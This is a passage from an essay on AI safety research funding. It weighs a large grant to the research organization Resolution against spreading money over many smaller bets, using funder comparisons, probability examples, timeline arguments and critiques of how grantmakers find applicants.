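| Alignment Project, first round | about $36M | 60 | 4.4 |
| SFF, 2025 | about $35M | 88 | 4.6 |
| Schmidt Sciences' first safety grants | over $10M | 27 | 16 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $10M offered | 50 | 16 |
| Manifund's regranting since 2023 | about $5M | 331 | 31 |
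| BlueDot's Rapid Grants | $4.3M | 1,362 | 37 |
| grantmaking.ai | $1M | No figure | 160 |

All seven together total a little over $100 million, slightly less than Resolution's base grant. Resolution hasn't said how large its regranting budget is, but that budget alone could be significant by the standards of these seven. Even 2 percent of the base grant would be $2.2 million, more than Manifund's regrantors gave in their whole 2025 cycle.

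The grant can look as if it concentrates decisions. One funder approved it, and a handful of research directors will have substantial autonomy over their areas but all report to Irving. Two groups that used to set their own priorities now belong to one organization. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by competing with other groups for them. It also doesn't plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, which could reduce opportunities for newcomers.

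Resolution's bets all depend on automated research as well as on the usefulness of theory. Resolution plans to rely heavily on AI systems to do research, and says it isn't confident this will work in time. If automation fails, or if AI companies refuse to give outsiders access to their best models, its research areas will all slow down together.

This correlation may not cost much, though. Suppose Resolution has five bets, each with a 20 percent chance of success if automation works and 4 percent if it doesn't, and automation has a 50 percent chance of working. The chance of at least one success is

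0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.96⁵) = 43 percent.

Five independent bets with the same average chance of success, 12 percent, would have a 47 percent chance of producing at least one success. Resolution's bets would match that if working together made each of them about one-sixth more likely to succeed.

Resolution expects larger benefits than that, because its research areas could fill each other's gaps. For instance, researchers might prove that debate between AI systems is safe once training settles into a certain pattern, but the proof is useless if training never reaches that pattern. Learning theory could show whether it does. Combining two such partial results might take years if the researchers work in separate organizations, but only a week if they share a building. The ten-bet example leaves this out because it assumes that each bet succeeds or fails independently.

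The grant can also look like a way to scale a neglected line of work. Resolution's plans overlap with developmental interpretability, asymptotic guarantees and heuristic explanations. According to the 2025 map, these three areas had between 16 and 70 people in total, compared with more than 500 in iterative alignment. Resolution could roughly double that number, although many of its first staff already worked in these areas and it may hire others from them. Resolution argues that safety research inside AI companies has collapsed into "too few total bets," most of them purely empirical. It is not a neutral judge of this, but the map partly supports its claim.

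Resolution has also stayed outside the companies, partly so that it can speak freely if it finds only obstacles to alignment. This independence is valuable for the field, but it would be more convincing if Resolution had a second large funder.

The grant probably makes Coefficient Giving's portfolio more concentrated by organization and the field's portfolio somewhat wider by topic. Which effect matters more depends on how independent the research directors are. In two years, an auditor could check whether any of them came from outside the two founding groups, whether any works from a premise that Irving doubts, and how much of the regranting budget went to people with no previous connection to Resolution. Whether the conditional $52 million is paid out won't settle these questions, because the announced conditions concern growth and computing needs, not research findings.

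### When time may be short

The strongest case for fewer, larger bets is that small ones take too long to grow. Timaeus received its first grants in 2023, and its team did not join an organization with very large funding until 2026. If AI systems powerful enough to transform the world arrive in three years, a project that starts today and follows the same path will reach full size too late to matter. Coefficient Giving thinks such systems may arrive within a few years, and points out that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, about as much as in all of 2025.

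Resolution adds that separate organizations learn from each other too slowly. If they exchange ideas every six months and have three years left, they get only six chances to build on each other's work, while researchers who talk every week get about 150. Access to the most advanced models may also require good security, and a large organization can spread the cost of that over all its research. It can also buy far more computing power than a small nonprofit.

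A shortage of capable people strengthens the case for concentrating funding. If only one team can use $160 million well, splitting it equally among four teams gives three-quarters of it to weaker ones. One large grant also takes much less of a funder's scarce staff time than a hundred small ones.

But having little time also removes the chance to correct a mistake. In the ten-bet example, splitting the bets between two premises raised the chance of at least one success from 45 to 56 percent. If there is time for a second round of ten bets, a funder who put the first ten on one premise can put the next ten on the other, for a total chance of 69 percent. A funder who splits both rounds also gets 69 percent. Splitting therefore adds 11 points when there is only one round, but with two rounds it is no better than trying the premises in turn.

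When time is short, funders have a reason to support research based on different premises at once. Two or three large grants, each based on a different premise, would capture most of the benefit, so funders don't need to make many tiny ones. Coefficient Giving does some of this with timelines. One of its AI teams plans for transformative AI in the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different possibilities.

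The disagreement then comes down to whether a second or third team exists that could use a large grant on a different premise. Funders who look mainly among people they know will tend to underestimate the chance that one does. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, makes this point about grantmakers who think of a project and then search their own networks for someone to run it. She also says that evaluations at Coefficient Giving regularly take months. Coefficient Giving has since described much faster decisions, but its two clearest examples are Resolution, led by UK AISI's former chief scientist, and an institute led by Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, which it approved 12 days after the first conversation. It is easy to decide quickly about people this well known, so these cases don't show how long a good but unknown applicant would wait.

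Kim proposes separating ideas from the people who carry them out. The Institute for Progress, a policy research group, already pays $10,000 for a project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea, even if the person who suggests it doesn't want to run the project. It then helps find someone who does. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, wants to employ people full-time to find problems no existing organization covers. When the plan is already finished, a funder only has to judge whether an applicant can carry it out, which should make it easier to fund a stranger.

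This could add more teams than new premises, because the same people write the plans and decide what the field needs. Kim also wants large funders to work from an explicit strategy for making AI safe. A written strategy would make a funder's premises much easier to audit, but if every grant has to fit it, the whole portfolio depends on the strategy being right.

A commenter on Kim's post would instead spread small amounts over many projects. He argues that funders can't tell in advance who will succeed, that references are unreliable because referees have little reason to be honest, and that rejecting people without credentials is a mistake. If he is right, a funder's belief that only one team can use a large grant is weak evidence that no other team could. A few hundred small grants to people the staff don't know would cost a small fraction of what Resolution received, and might reveal a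 second team that could use a large grant.
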